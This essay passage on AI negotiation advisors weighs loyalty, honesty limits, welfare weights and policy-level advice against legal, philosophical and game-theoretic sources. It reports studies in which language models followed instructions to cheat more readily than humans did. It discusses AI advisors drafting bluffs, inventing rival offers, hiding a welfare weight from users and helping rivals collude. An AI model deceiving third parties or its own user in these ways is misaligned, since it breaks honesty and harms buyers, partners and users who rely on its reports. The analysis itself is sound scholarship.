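James White, a law professor, explained in *Machiavelli and the Bar* (1980) why a stricter rule would be hard to follow. He imagines a defendant who has authorised his lawyer to settle for up to $100,000. The plaintiff's lawyer says that $90,000 would probably settle the case, and asks whether the defendant would pay it. If the defendant's lawyer says yes, the bargaining ends, even if the plaintiff would have taken half as much. If he says no, he is lying, and if he hesitates, he may give the answer away. White thought that misleading an opponent about one's settling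 point was part of the essence of negotiation. He also pointed out that negotiations happen in private, so a strict rule would be hard to enforce and would put the lawyers who obeyed it at a disadvantage.

Albert Carr defended bluffing more generally in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968). He compared business to poker, in which bluffing is part of the game but marking the cards is cheating. He argued that business has its own ethics, and that a businessperson who misleads others within the law and the rules of the game does nothing wrong, because nobody in business expects the whole truth.

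Arthur Applbaum disputes this kind of argument in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999). A lawyer who tries to make someone believe something false is deceiving them, even if what she does can also be described as advocacy. The rules of a game can justify some deception if the players have agreed to them, as poker players do. But a family buying its first house may not know the rules, and can't easily refuse to play. Applbaum's objection also applies to an AI company that defends its product's conduct by saying the product is only an assistant.

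Joseph Heath, in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), argues that the purpose of competition limits how firms may compete. Competition for profit leaves some people worse off, but society permits it because it pushes prices towards the level at which supply meets demand, and so tends to use resources efficiently. This justifies only tactics that contribute to that efficiency. A firm may win customers with a lower price or a better product, but it should not profit from market failures, for example by exploiting its customers' ignorance or by polluting, even if the law allows it. Heath agrees with Carr that business is adversarial, but sets stricter limits on how people may compete.

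### Five requests in one house sale

Suppose the seller of a house would take as little as $400,000. She asks her advisor for help with four tactics, and the buyer asks his own advisor about a fifth.

The seller first wants to keep her reservation price secret, and none of the sources objects to this. A buyer who knew her reservation price and hid his own could offer little more than $400,000, leaving her almost none of the gains. To prepare her for White's awkward question, the advisor can also suggest that she refuse to discuss her reservation price from the start, so that a later refusal reveals nothing.

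Next, she wants to bluff by saying that she can't accept less than $425,000. The lawyers' rule would ordinarily permit this, and White and Carr would expect it. Applbaum still considers it deception, and harder to justify if the buyer doesn't know that sellers talk this way.

Heath's efficiency test is harder to apply. Suppose the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $400,000 to $450,000. If both sides revealed their limits and split the difference, each would gain $12,500 on average. If the seller instead insists on $425,000, half the possible buyers walk away. She still gains $12,500 on average, but the buyer's average gain falls to $6,250, so a quarter of the joint gains is lost. She can't get the more efficient result just by being honest herself, because the buyer could take advantage of her honesty.

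The loss comes from the seller insisting on the price, and it would be the same if she truthfully said, "My price is $425,000 and I won't negotiate." Efficiency alone is therefore no reason to forbid the bluff but allow the firm price. The reason to treat them differently is that the bluff is a lie, and an advisor that wants to avoid lying can recommend the firm price instead. If the buyer finds it equally convincing, the seller loses only the option of quietly backing down.

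**Inventing a rival buyer.** The seller then asks for a message saying that someone else has offered $435,000. This is a false statement of fact, and the buyer may reasonably rely on it because a real offer would be evidence of the house's value and of how soon he might lose it. A lawyer could not make the statement, and a buyer who relied on it may be able to sue. In *Beavers v. Lamplighters Realty* (1976), an Oklahoma appeals court held that a house buyer could sue over an estate agent's lie about a competing purchaser. Even Carr, who compares bluffing in business to poker, accepts only bluffs that are legal. The advisor should refuse to write the message, and can suggest that the seller look for a real second buyer before she answers the first.

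**Concealing a structural defect.** The house also has a cracked foundation, which would cost $60,000 to repair. The buyer would pay up to $440,000 for a sound house, so this one is worth at most $380,000 to him. The seller would rather keep it than take less than $400,000, so no price would benefit both of them. If she hides the crack and sells for $420,000, she gains $20,000 and he loses $40,000.

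This is why hiding the defect differs from hiding the reservation price, although the seller keeps quiet in both cases. Her reservation price is the least she will accept, while the crack changes what the buyer is getting. The law reflects this difference, since most US states require home sellers to disclose at least some known defects. Heath's test rules out hiding the crack even where the law doesn't, because the seller profits from the buyer's ignorance and the house goes to someone who values it less. An advisor that followed OpenAI's 2025 rules would refuse to help her hide the crack, but it would not warn the buyer.

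**Exploiting distress.** At a viewing, the seller starts crying and tells the buyer that she is getting divorced and has to move within a month. The buyer asks his advisor how to use this. He wouldn't have to lie or break the law, so neither Rule 4.1 nor Carr's argument is a reason to hold back. Heath's argument might be one if the buyer got a low price because the seller lacked time to find other buyers. Anthropic wants Claude to be considerate towards the other party and to take vulnerability into account, and Newsroom America's account of care in the Model Spec supports the same approach. But neither source specifies what price would be fair.

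It may help to separate using the information that the seller is in a hurry from trying to impair her judgment. Suppose she would rather have $405,000 in two weeks than $420,000 in three months. An offer to buy quickly at $405,000 then benefits both her and the buyer, even though he makes it because he knows she is in a hurry. But phoning her late at night and demanding an answer before she can talk to anyone works by preventing her from thinking. An advisor who holds the second view can recommend the quick offer and refuse to help with the phone call.

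The sources agree most in allowing secrecy and forbidding fraud. They disagree about bluffing and taking advantage of another party's distress, which the law leaves people fairly free to do. An advisor that follows only the law will therefore be close to Carr's position. An advisor that also has moral limits needs a reason for each one, and honesty, consent and efficiency don't always support the same limits.

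### Advising a lie and writing it

An advisor can explain that sellers often bluff, recommend that this seller bluff, or draft the message for her. A delegate can also send the message to the buyer. Those who hold the second view need a position on each of these acts, because refusing even to explain how people bluff would leave honest users less able to protect themselves.

Lawyers have separate rules for what they say to other people (Model Rule 4.1) and what they advise clients to do (Model Rule 1.2(d)). The second rule forbids them to counsel or assist a client in conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent, but lets them discuss the legal consequences of any course of action. A lawyer can therefore explain to the seller the legal consequences of inventing a rival buyer, but can't help her do it. The bluff about her minimum price is usually neither a false statement of material fact nor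 a fraud, so the lawyer can recommend it to her and also use it when talking to the buyer.

Anthropic divides the cases differently, applying its strict standard of honesty to what Claude sincerely asserts in its own voice. Whether Claude should help a user deceive someone else depends on the possible harm and on Claude's other values. As a delegate, Claude therefore shouldn't tell the buyer that the seller's minimum is $425,000, although a human lawyer could. As an advisor, it might still draft that sentence for the seller to send if it judged the harm small enough. It would also have to weigh the standard against deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

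There is some reason to treat the two cases differently. A seller who receives a draft can change it or decide not to send it, and she is responsible for what she tells the buyer. People who talk directly to an AI system also need to be able to believe what it tells them. But the false sentence misleads the buyer in the same way whoever sends it, and a seller who can send the draft with one click may not think about it much. The harm to the buyer should therefore matter at least as much as who sends the message.

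An advisor that refuses a request also has to be honest with its user. If inventing a rival offer would probably have raised the price, the advisor shouldn't claim that honesty always gets a better price. It can say that it won't help with the lie and then offer the best honest plan. A user who knows what the advisor has left out can judge how much she loses because of the limits.

### When the user gives only a vague goal

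A user may get an AI system to lie for her without requesting a lie, by telling it to get the best price it can and not asking how. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues examined how people use this kind of freedom in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

In the basic task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it, and controlled the machine by writing explicit rules for what it should report after each result, choosing the examples it would learn from, or setting a dial somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit.

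| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% |
| A machine following explicit rules | about 75% |
| A machine trained on chosen examples | about half |
| A machine with a goal set by dial | 12–16% |

Participants who used the dial could get the machine to lie without telling it to. Those who wrote rules had to specify each false report, and far fewer of them cheated.

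In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. They did not consistently ask for more cheating from the models than from the humans. But the models were much more likely to follow instructions to cheat fully, which most of the humans refused to do. Adding a prohibition to the prompt reduced cheating most when it named the specific kind of cheating, though it usually didn't stop all of it. The models in these studies are now old, so current ones may comply more or less often. The finding about vague goals depends less on the model, because it concerns what people choose to ask for.

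These machines were delegates, whereas an advisor gives its user more chance to notice a lie. If it recommends falsely claiming that there is another buyer, she has to read the suggestion and decide whether to use it, so her position is closer to that of the participants who wrote explicit rules. That might make her more honest, but Köbis and colleagues didn't test advisors. The experiments on dishonest advice in a later section are more direct evidence.

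The results do support one feature of OpenAI's 2025 rule, which let only an explicit instruction override the default against misleading people. Under that rule, a request for the best price did not count as permission to lie. The user would have to ask for the lie, and the gap between the 75% and 12–16% honesty rates suggests that many people wouldn't. This requirement would not stop everyone, since about a quarter of the participants who had to write explicit rules still cheated.

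### Honest and lawful advice to defect

Limits on tactics don't prevent some of the harm that advice can cause. In the public goods game with four players, a user who keeps her $10 instead of putting it in the pot gains $5, and each of the other three loses $5. An advisor that tells her to keep the money is being truthful about what earns her the most, and she breaks no law or promise by following the advice. But if all four players get the same advice and follow it, each ends with $10 instead of the $20 they would have if everyone contributed.

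A limit against breaking promises would apply to the joint project, because the partners have agreed on the work, but it would not apply if they had never agreed on anything. A broader limit like Heath's, against gaining by making others worse off, might cover the public goods game too. But almost every move in a game affects someone else, so the advisor would have to decide which effects are serious enough to count. If it decides by comparing the user's gain with the others' losses, it has adopted the third view.

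Defenders of the second view can reply that these decisions belong to the user. The advisor can tell her that keeping the $10 earns her $5 and costs the others $15 in total, and she may then decide to contribute. This fits the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec. They allow the model to raise consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her actual decision.

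They can also reply that changing the game is a job for institutions. Suppose the two partners sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays a penalty of 3. A defector then gets 4 instead of 7 if the other partner cooperates, and −1 instead of 2 if the other defects. Cooperating yields 5 and 1 in those cases, so each partner does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. A loyal advisor can recommend such a contract purely for the user's sake, because the user gets 5 with it and 2 without it. Institutions can also discourage cooperation that harms outsiders, as laws against price-fixing do.

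This is a good reply when the players can make an agreement and someone can enforce it. The partners can sign a contract, but strangers deciding whether to contribute to a shared cause often can't, and a contract may cost more than a small project is worth. Institutions also rely on many people cooperating voluntarily. If advisors persuade those people that cooperating isn't in their interest, the institutions will have more to enforce. New laws to address this may take years, while millions of people can get the advice at once.

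## The view that the advisor should weigh everyone's interests

On the third view, a loss to someone else counts against a recommendation even if the user would cause it honestly and lawfully. In the public goods game, an advisor with this view compares the user's $5 gain from keeping her money with the others' $15 loss before recommending anything, so it needs to know how much the others' dollars should count.

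### Whose goals the AI should serve

AI researchers often say that an aligned system does what "we" want, without saying who "we" are. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, and it makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed.

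The two kinds of alignment differ when a system creates externalities, but social alignment doesn't require the system to avoid all of them. A firm that improves its product takes customers from its rival, and most societies accept this because buyers benefit. The system only has to give each harm and benefit the weight that society would give it.

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, describe alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them over another. It favours the user over society if it lets her dominate other people or creates negative externalities. It can also favour society over the user, for example by unduly limiting her freedom for the sake of national security. Assistants should therefore be "loyal but not too loyal"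 to their users.

In medicine, the user asking for advice is not always the one affected by it. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) examines AI advisors that give in to a caregiver's wishes at the expense of the patient, who may be a person or an animal. The first view's argument that each side can get its own advisor doesn't work here, because many patients can't get one.

### Why good advisors can fail together

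Cooperative AI is the study of how to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) contrasts it with work on "vertical" coordination, between a person and an AI that should serve her. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" coordination, among several people whose preferences all count. The two partners with loyal advisors have solved the vertical problem perfectly, yet they still get 2 each instead of 5. To do better, they need skills that research on the vertical problem tends to neglect, such as bargaining, communicating credibly and making commitments.

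This argument supports the third view's account of the problem more than its solution. Dafoe and colleagues take people's preferences as given and look for ways to reach joint gains, such as the contract that penalises a partner who defects. Gabriel and colleagues go further and want assistants to consider the wider effects of their recommendations, partly because laws can't settle every social dilemma. One of their examples is whether to buy a ticket for a neighbourhood fireworks show that you can see well from the street. An advisor that considers only a selfish user's payoff will tell her to watch from the street, and if everyone does that, there may be no show next year.

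### The welfare weight

The simplest way to put the third view into practice is to recommend the action that maximises

user's payoff + λ × (sum of everyone else's payoffs).

The welfare weight λ is 0 for a purely loyal advisor and 1 for one that weighs everyone's interests equally. In the public goods game, the advisor recommends contributing if λ is above 5/15, or 1/3.

In the running dilemma, if the counterpart cooperates, cooperating scores 5 + 5λ and defecting scores 7 + λ, so the advisor recommends cooperating when λ is above 1/2. If the counterpart defects, cooperating scores 1 + 7λ and defecting scores 2 + 2λ, so the advisor recommends cooperating when λ is above 1/5.

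If both partners have advisors with λ above 1/2, both advisors recommend cooperating whatever they forecast, and each user gets 5. The users don't need a contract or any prospect of meeting again. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) found a similar effect in simulations of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. As both players put more weight on each other's payoffs, play shifted sharply from mutual defection to sustained cooperation.

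The lower threshold against a defector is troubling. If λ is between 1/5 and 1/2, the advisor tells the user to defect on a partner who cooperates and to cooperate with one who defects, because cooperating with a defector lowers her payoff by only 1 and raises his by 5, whereas cooperating with a cooperator lowers hers by 2 and raises his by 4. This advice is the opposite of what most people would consider fair, and of what a user who dislikes inequality would want.

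Cooperating with a defector is the correct advice under this rule, because the two partners get 8 in total, compared with 4 if both defect. But the user gets 1, while her partner gets 7 by leaving her to do the work. A partner who expects this advice has good reason to defect.

Part of the problem is that the rule adds up payoffs without considering who gets them. Korinek and Balwit point out that a sum is only one way to measure social welfare. Another, named after the philosopher John Rawls, ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does. In the dilemma, it favours cooperating with a cooperator (the worse-off player gets 5 rather than 1) and defecting against a defector (2 rather than 1). These choices match most people's sense of fairness, but the Rawlsian measure gives no weight to the gains of anyone better off.

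### When the rule favours competition

The same rule can lead the advisor to recommend against cooperating when the game affects outsiders. Suppose the two partners are instead rival sellers with the same payoffs, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Each seller who defects by cutting prices saves the customers 6.

If the rival keeps his prices high and the user cuts hers, she earns 2 more, he earns 4 less and the customers save 6. The rival and the customers together gain 2, so the advisor recommends cutting prices whatever λ is. If the rival cuts his prices, the user earns 1 more by cutting hers, he earns 5 less and the customers again save 6, so the advice is the same. The total, including what customers save, is 10 if both sellers keep prices high and 16 if both cut them.

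If λ is above 1/2, an advisor that counted only the players and left out the customers would wrongly tell both sellers to keep their prices high. The third view therefore depends on counting everyone affected. Dafoe and colleagues give other examples of cooperation that societies forbid for good reason, such as students sharing answers in an exam. They still expect that large, widely shared improvements in people's ability to cooperate will do more good than harm, partly because cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while the harm to those left out is only a side effect. This is plausible as a general tendency, but it doesn't help an advisor decide whether a particular pair of sellers should cooperate.

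### What the advisor can know

Critics of the third view object that an advisor hears from only one side and may not know what the others stand to lose. This is less of a problem for counterparts than it seems, because even a loyal advisor needs much of the same information about them. To predict whether a buyer will walk away from a price of $90, for example, it has to estimate the most he will pay. A rough estimate is often enough. If λ is 0.6 and the partner is sure to cooperate, the advisor should recommend cooperating as long as it expects defection to cost the partner more than about 3.3. The true cost is 4, so its estimate can be somewhat low without changing the advice.

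Outsiders' interests are harder to weigh, because outsiders make no moves for the advisor to forecast and the user may never mention them. Korinek and Balwit hold that one must know a system's effects before judging its social alignment, and they suggest impact assessments like those that governments require for roads and pipelines. The advisor can't investigate these effects during a single conversation, but a developer could assess a whole category of advice this way, such as advice to landlords on setting rents.

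The user can also exploit the rule. If she knows that the advisor weighs her partner's losses, she can tell it that he hardly needs the money. The first view's argument about trust applies here too.

### Exploitation by people with selfish advisors

Suppose the user's advisor has a λ of 0.6 and her partner's advisor is loyal only to him. She cooperates, he defects, and she gets 1 while he gets 7. With a loyal advisor of her own, she would have got 2. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that we should ask which arrangements can last once all the parties adapt to each other. An unconditional weight does badly by this standard because others can learn to exploit it, and users who notice may switch to a loyal advisor.

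The advisor could instead make the weight depend on how the counterpart behaves. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, model people who do this. Each person's weight on another's payoff has a fixed part, *a*, and a reciprocal part, *r*. The total is *a* + *r* if the other person contributes fully to a shared project and *a* − *r* if he contributes nothing. In the running dilemma, an advisor using only a fixed weight of 0.3 gives the troubling advice to defect on cooperators and cooperate with defectors. Setting *r* to 0.3 as well makes the weight 0.6 for a cooperator and zero for a defector, which reverses both recommendations.

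Hwang and Bowles also show that unconditional altruism can reduce cooperation in a group. In their model, people contribute partly because others punish those who don't, and altruists are less willing to punish. If *r* is 0.6 and *a* is zero, people punish anyone who contributes less than half of the maximum. If *a* rises to 0.3, they punish only those who contribute less than a quarter, so over some range more altruism leads to lower contributions. In one experiment they cite, students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment, a small effect consistent with the model. An advisor that always talks its user out of retaliating could therefore weaken the threat of punishment that helps keep other people cooperating.

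Another remedy is to limit how much the user can lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives methods of aligning AI that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. In the dilemma, the user can guarantee herself 2 by defecting, so her advisor could recommend cooperating only if her expected payoff from it is at least 2, which requires her partner to have at least a 25% chance of cooperating.

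Both remedies require the advisor to predict what the counterpart will do. This is easier in repeated games, where the advisor can observe the counterpart's earlier choices. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small language model trained on repeated dilemmas learned to cooperate with copies of itself and with agents that always cooperate, and to defect against agents that always defect. When the players meet only once and choose at the same time, the advisor must rely on its forecast alone. If *a* and *r* are both 0.3, it should recommend cooperating only if the counterpart is more than about 71% likely to cooperate.

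### Who chooses λ

The choice of λ changes the advice in several of the earlier examples. The table compares the seller choosing between $80 and $90, the candidate who gains $5,500 on average by asking for $165,000, and the user in the running dilemma. It assumes that withdrawing leaves the employer no better or worse off.

| λ | Seller's price | Candidate | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
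|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90 | Ask for more | Defect | Defect |
| 0.3 | $80 | Ask for more | Defect | Cooperate |
| 0.6 | $80 | Ask for more | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 1 | $80 | Don't ask | Cooperate | Cooperate |

An advisor would tell the candidate not to ask only if its λ were above about 0.73, so her case is a weaker objection to this view than it seemed. The threshold would be higher if the rule counted a dollar as worth more to her than to a large employer.

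It is unclear who should pick λ. If the user picks it, it describes her own generosity, and an advisor that applies it is loyal to her. If a company picks it, the company influences the terms of millions of deals between people who never agreed to its choice. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfect altruist who misjudges what society wants would become a dictator. The company cannot simply combine everyone's preferences to work out what society wants. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method of combining preferences always gives a consistent ranking and meets a few other reasonable conditions, unless one person's preferences decide everything.

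Defenders of the third view can reply that λ = 0 is a choice too. Models may also acquire a weight that nobody chose. *Social Priors* (2026) measured which tasks a language model preferred and found that it favoured helping the user over helping a third party. Two versions of the model that were trained further, one labelled prosocial and the other antisocial, both favoured helping the third party. These preferences between tasks may not carry over to advice, but they suggest that a developer who ignores λ can still change it by accident.

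People also don't have to agree on an exact number. Korinek and Balwit suggest aligning AI with the rankings that nearly everyone shares and leaving people free to choose in other cases. Most people might agree that an advisor shouldn't help its user gain $10 by costing a stranger $10,000, even if they disagree about the seller's $90. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, similarly argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to discover which moral principles are true.

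Gabriel and colleagues doubt that an assistant should always weigh interests. People have rights, including a right to privacy, that an assistant should respect without calculating whether violating them would do more good than harm. In the example of the house with the cracked foundation, the seller gains $20,000 by hiding the crack and the buyer loses $40,000, so an advisor that relied only on the formula would recommend the fraud at any λ below 1/2. A welfare weight therefore can't replace the second view's limits, though it could guide the advisor's choice among the actions those limits permit.

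### Hidden weights and disclosed costs

An advisor that gives weight λ to other players' interests without telling the user deceives her. If she asks which price would earn her the most and the advisor says $80 for the buyer's sake, she will wrongly believe that $80 would earn her the most.

People seem to care about an advisor's reasons as well as its conclusions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 participants compared three AI advisors on eight everyday moral dilemmas. One gave recommendations that matched the participant's values, another gave reasons that matched them, and the third did both. Participants most often chose the advisor that matched only on reasons when they wanted advice, but shifted towards the one that matched on both for tasks that would give the AI more autonomy. The study used moral dilemmas rather than negotiations, but the result suggests that many users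 would mind a hidden reason even if they liked the advice.

The advisor could avoid deception by disclosing the weight it gives to other players' interests. It might tell the seller that $90 would earn her more, but that it recommends $80 because it gives some weight to the buyer's losses. She can then follow the recommendation, ignore it or find another advisor.

A less intrusive advisor would tell the user which option earns her the most and how much others would lose by it, then let her decide. It would tell the seller that asking for $90 instead of $80 earns her about $2.50 more on average and costs the buyer about $12.50. This doesn't require anyone to choose λ. The user can also apply what she knows about the other person, and she has less reason to mislead the advisor, because what she says about the other person's needs doesn't change which option the advisor names as most profitable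 for her.

Disclosing effects on others still requires some judgment about how much weight to give them, because almost any choice affects someone and the advisor can't list every effect. If it mentions only losses above a certain size, that cutoff works much like a small welfare weight. The wording matters too, since "costs the buyer $12.50" may influence the seller more than "lowers the buyer's expected gain". When the advisor acts as a delegate, the user has no chance to consider these effects before each move.

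It is debatable whether an advisor still holds the third view if it only tells the user how her choices would harm others. A loyal advisor would often say the same things, because many users care about other people and would want to know. The two differ when the user says that she doesn't care what happens to her partner and asks the advisor to stop mentioning him. A loyal advisor can stop, since the information no longer helps her, but an advisor that discloses the harm for the partner's sake has a reason to mention it at least once more before she acts. Still, if it always leaves the decision to her and never recommends anything that leaves her with less, it is closer to a loyal advisor with an added duty to inform. It also can't solve the dilemma for two selfish users, who will both defect and get 2 each even after hearing how much defecting hurts the other.

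## The view that an advisor to many players should choose its advice as a policy

On the fourth view, an AI system that millions of people consult should judge its advice as a policy for all its users. The other three views judge a recommendation by its effects on one user and the people affected by her choice. When both partners in a joint project ask the same system whether to do their share of the work, it gives them both the same answer. When advising one partner, it can't treat the other's choice as independent of its advice, because it is advising that partner too. It should therefore choose the policy that serves its users best when they deal with each other.

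This argument applies even to an advisor that cares only about its users, because it can still go wrong by ignoring its own influence. If it tells every job candidate to negotiate, for example, employers may change their offers in response, and its forecast will no longer hold.

### How large a share of the players the advisor needs

Suppose a common advisor guides a share *p* of the players in the running dilemma, and its users follow its advice. Players meet at random, and those who don't use the advisor cooperate with probability *c*. If the advisor tells all its users to cooperate, their average payoff is

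5*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 + 4*c*).

The first term covers meetings with other users, and the second covers meetings with everyone else. If the advisor tells all its users to defect, they average

2*p* + (1 − *p*)(2 + 5*c*).

Cooperating gains users 3 each when they meet each other and costs them 1 + *c* on average when they meet anyone else. It gives them the higher average when 3*p* > (1 − *p*)(1 + *c*), or

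*p* > (1 + *c*)/(4 + *c*).

The advisor needs to advise more than a quarter of the players if all the others defect, more than a third if half of the others cooperate, and more than two fifths if they all cooperate. These are shares of the people playing this particular game, so an advisor with few users overall could still guide enough players if most of the tenants in one building use it.

Each user would still gain by ignoring the advice. Suppose the advisor guides 40% of the players and everyone else defects. Its users average 2.6 if they all cooperate and 2 if they all defect. But a user who defects while the other users cooperate averages 4, as do the people who never consulted the advisor. If she asks which action would earn her the most, an honest advisor has to tell her that defecting would.

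A user's partner is also a user with probability *p*, so an advisor that tries to maximize its users' total payoff gives the partner's payoff weight *p*. This weight takes the place of the welfare weight λ from the third view. The advisor gives no weight to people who never use it.

The formula assumes that every user gets the same advice, which isn't always best for the users as a group. Suppose the advisor guides a quarter of the players and the rest defect. Its users average 2 whether it tells them all to cooperate or all to defect. Telling a random half to cooperate and the other half to defect raises the average to about 2.06. But those told to cooperate get only 1.5 while those told to defect get about 2.6, so an advisor that maximized only the average would be sacrificing some of its users to benefit the others.

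### When several providers compete

Shaki and colleagues model a setting with several such advisors. Each advisor has a fixed share of the clients in each role of a game, such as buyer and seller. Clients meet at random and follow their advisor's instructions. An advisor wants the highest total payoff for its own clients, but it doesn't know who advises their counterparts, or even whether two of its clients are playing each other. The advisors are therefore players in a larger game, in which a move is a set of instructions to all of an advisor's clients.

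In a single-round game, choosing advice as a policy matters only if some provider advises clients in more than one role. If one provider advises only buyers and another only sellers, no two clients of the same provider play each other. Each provider can then do no better than recommend a best response, and the population plays a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The result can change when a provider advises both sides. In one example, two clients who cooperate get −2 each and two who defect get −4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. One provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and the other advises 10%. In the only equilibrium, the larger provider tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other. The smaller provider's clients also mostly meet those cooperators, so it tells them to defect. The larger provider's clients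 average −2.3 and the smaller one's average −0.4.

With the same shares in the running dilemma, the larger provider's users would get 4.6 and the smaller one's 6.5, so people would have a reason to switch. Shaki and colleagues hold the shares fixed and leave switching to future work. If each provider gives all its users the same advice, switching would probably continue until the smaller provider had about two fifths of the players, when it too would do best to recommend cooperating. But if ten providers each had a tenth of the players, none would have a large enough share, and all would recommend defecting.

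The effect of a provider's size depends on the game. A large share helps when people gain by doing the same thing. In another of the paper's examples, three players each choose one of two actions, and those in the majority share a prize of 100. If each provider picks an action at random for all its clients, clients of the provider with a 90% share average about 34.7, and clients of the provider with a 10% share average about 21.3. In a third game, where only a group of exactly four can win, a provider that guides four of the ten players does better for its clients than one that guides five.

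### When the providers meet again

Repeated play gives providers another reason to recommend cooperation, because they can punish each other. Shaki and colleagues prove a version of game theory's folk theorem. If the providers care enough about the future, they can come as close as they like to any achievable outcome that gives each provider more than the others could limit it to, and no provider could gain more than a very small amount by deviating.

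When a provider breaks the agreed pattern, the others can see that too many people defected, but not who advised them. The proof's solution is to review one provider at a time. The provider under review must make its clients depart from the pattern at random moments that only it knows. If another provider is cheating, its clients' departures will eventually coincide with these, and the change in behaviour will be too large for the provider under review to have caused alone. That clears the provider under review, and the review moves on to the next. If the departures are too frequent but never too large for the provider under review to have caused alone, the others punish it for a set number of rounds.

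This proves that cooperation is possible, assuming every provider knows the others' shares or at least how likely different shares are. The cooperation may not be good for outsiders, though. In the paper's example, investigators ask the planner, the burglar and the driver in a robbery who was responsible. If two of them name the third, the third pays a $2,100 fine and the other two get $1,000 each for helping. If each names a different person, all three go free. Providers advising the robbers could keep them blaming each other in a circle. Similarly, *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) notes that advice shared by rival sellers can act as a common signal that helps them keep prices high.

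### When users don't obey

All these results assume that clients do what their provider tells them. Shaki and colleagues defend this as an approximation, because people often follow AI advice even against their own judgment, and some clients will be software agents that reason little for themselves. In one study they cite, participants agreed with ChatGPT's wrong answer in 9 of 13 cases. But those participants presumably didn't know the answer was wrong, whereas users in the prisoner's dilemma can easily see that defecting gives them a higher payoff.

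If only some of an advisor's users follow its advice to cooperate, those who do can end up worse off than if all its users had defected. In the earlier example, where the advisor has 40% of the players, suppose only half of its users cooperate when told to. Its users still average 2.4, more than the 2 they would get if they all defected, but those who follow the advice average only 1.8, while those who ignore it average 3. The followers get more than 2 only if more than a quarter of all players cooperate, which here requires more than 62.5% of the advisor's users to obey.

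### Advice that each user has reason to follow

In some games, an advisor can coordinate its users without asking any of them to act against their own interest. Robert Aumann showed how in 1974, with an idea he called correlated equilibrium. His idea works in the game of chicken, which differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that mutual defection is the worst result for both players. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, use these payoffs:

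| | Player 2 defects | Player 2 cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

Each player wants to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. If they can't coordinate, they can each defect at random 40% of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium and gives each player 5.4 on average.

Now suppose an advisor picks one of three plans with equal probability: only player 1 defects, only player 2 defects, or both cooperate. It tells each player only her own part, but both know how it chooses. A player told to defect can infer that the other was told to cooperate. If the other obeys, she gets 9 by defecting and 7 by cooperating, so she follows the advice. A player told to cooperate knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to cooperate or defect. Cooperating then gives her 5 on average (the mean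 of 7 and 3), and defecting gives her 4.5 (the mean of 9 and 0), so she follows the advice too. Each player averages 6⅓.

The scheme works only if each player's advice stays private. If a player told to cooperate learned that the other player had been told the same, she would defect and get 9 instead of 7. The advisor must also know who is playing whom, and the providers in Shaki and colleagues' model don't know this.

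No scheme of this kind can produce cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best response whatever a user learns about the other player. The policy view is easiest to defend in games like chicken, where the same advice can be both good and selfish.

### What people do with such advice

Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma tested private recommendations in a version of chicken in 2007. Duffy and Feltovich report that people followed them about 80% of the time and earned well above the 20.4 expected in the equilibrium where players choose at random, but less than the 31.1 they would have earned if everyone had obeyed. People followed the recommendations more often when they played against a computer that always obeyed, so they seem to disregard advice partly because they doubt that the other player will follow theirs.

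Duffy and Feltovich then tested four advice schemes, showing each player only one. The 192 players, mostly undergraduates, played the game in the table above for 40 rounds against changing opponents, with recommendations in half of the rounds. They knew how often each pair of recommendations would come up, and the instructions made clear that the advice was optional.

| Scheme | Average payoff if all obey | Advice followed | Rate expected if players ignored it | Actual average payoff |
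|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's three plans | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| A coin toss decides who defects | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| One or both defect | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Both usually cooperate | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

The first three schemes are correlated equilibria, so each player does best by following the advice if the other does. Players mostly followed the first two but largely ignored the third, which would have left them worse off than playing without advice.

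The fourth scheme would have paid the most, but it isn't an equilibrium. A player advised to cooperate knows that the other will probably cooperate too, so she gains by defecting. In the last five rounds, players followed this advice only 51% of the time. Of the four schemes, this one is the closest to advising cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, so the result suggests that people would soon learn to disregard such advice if they kept playing against strangers.

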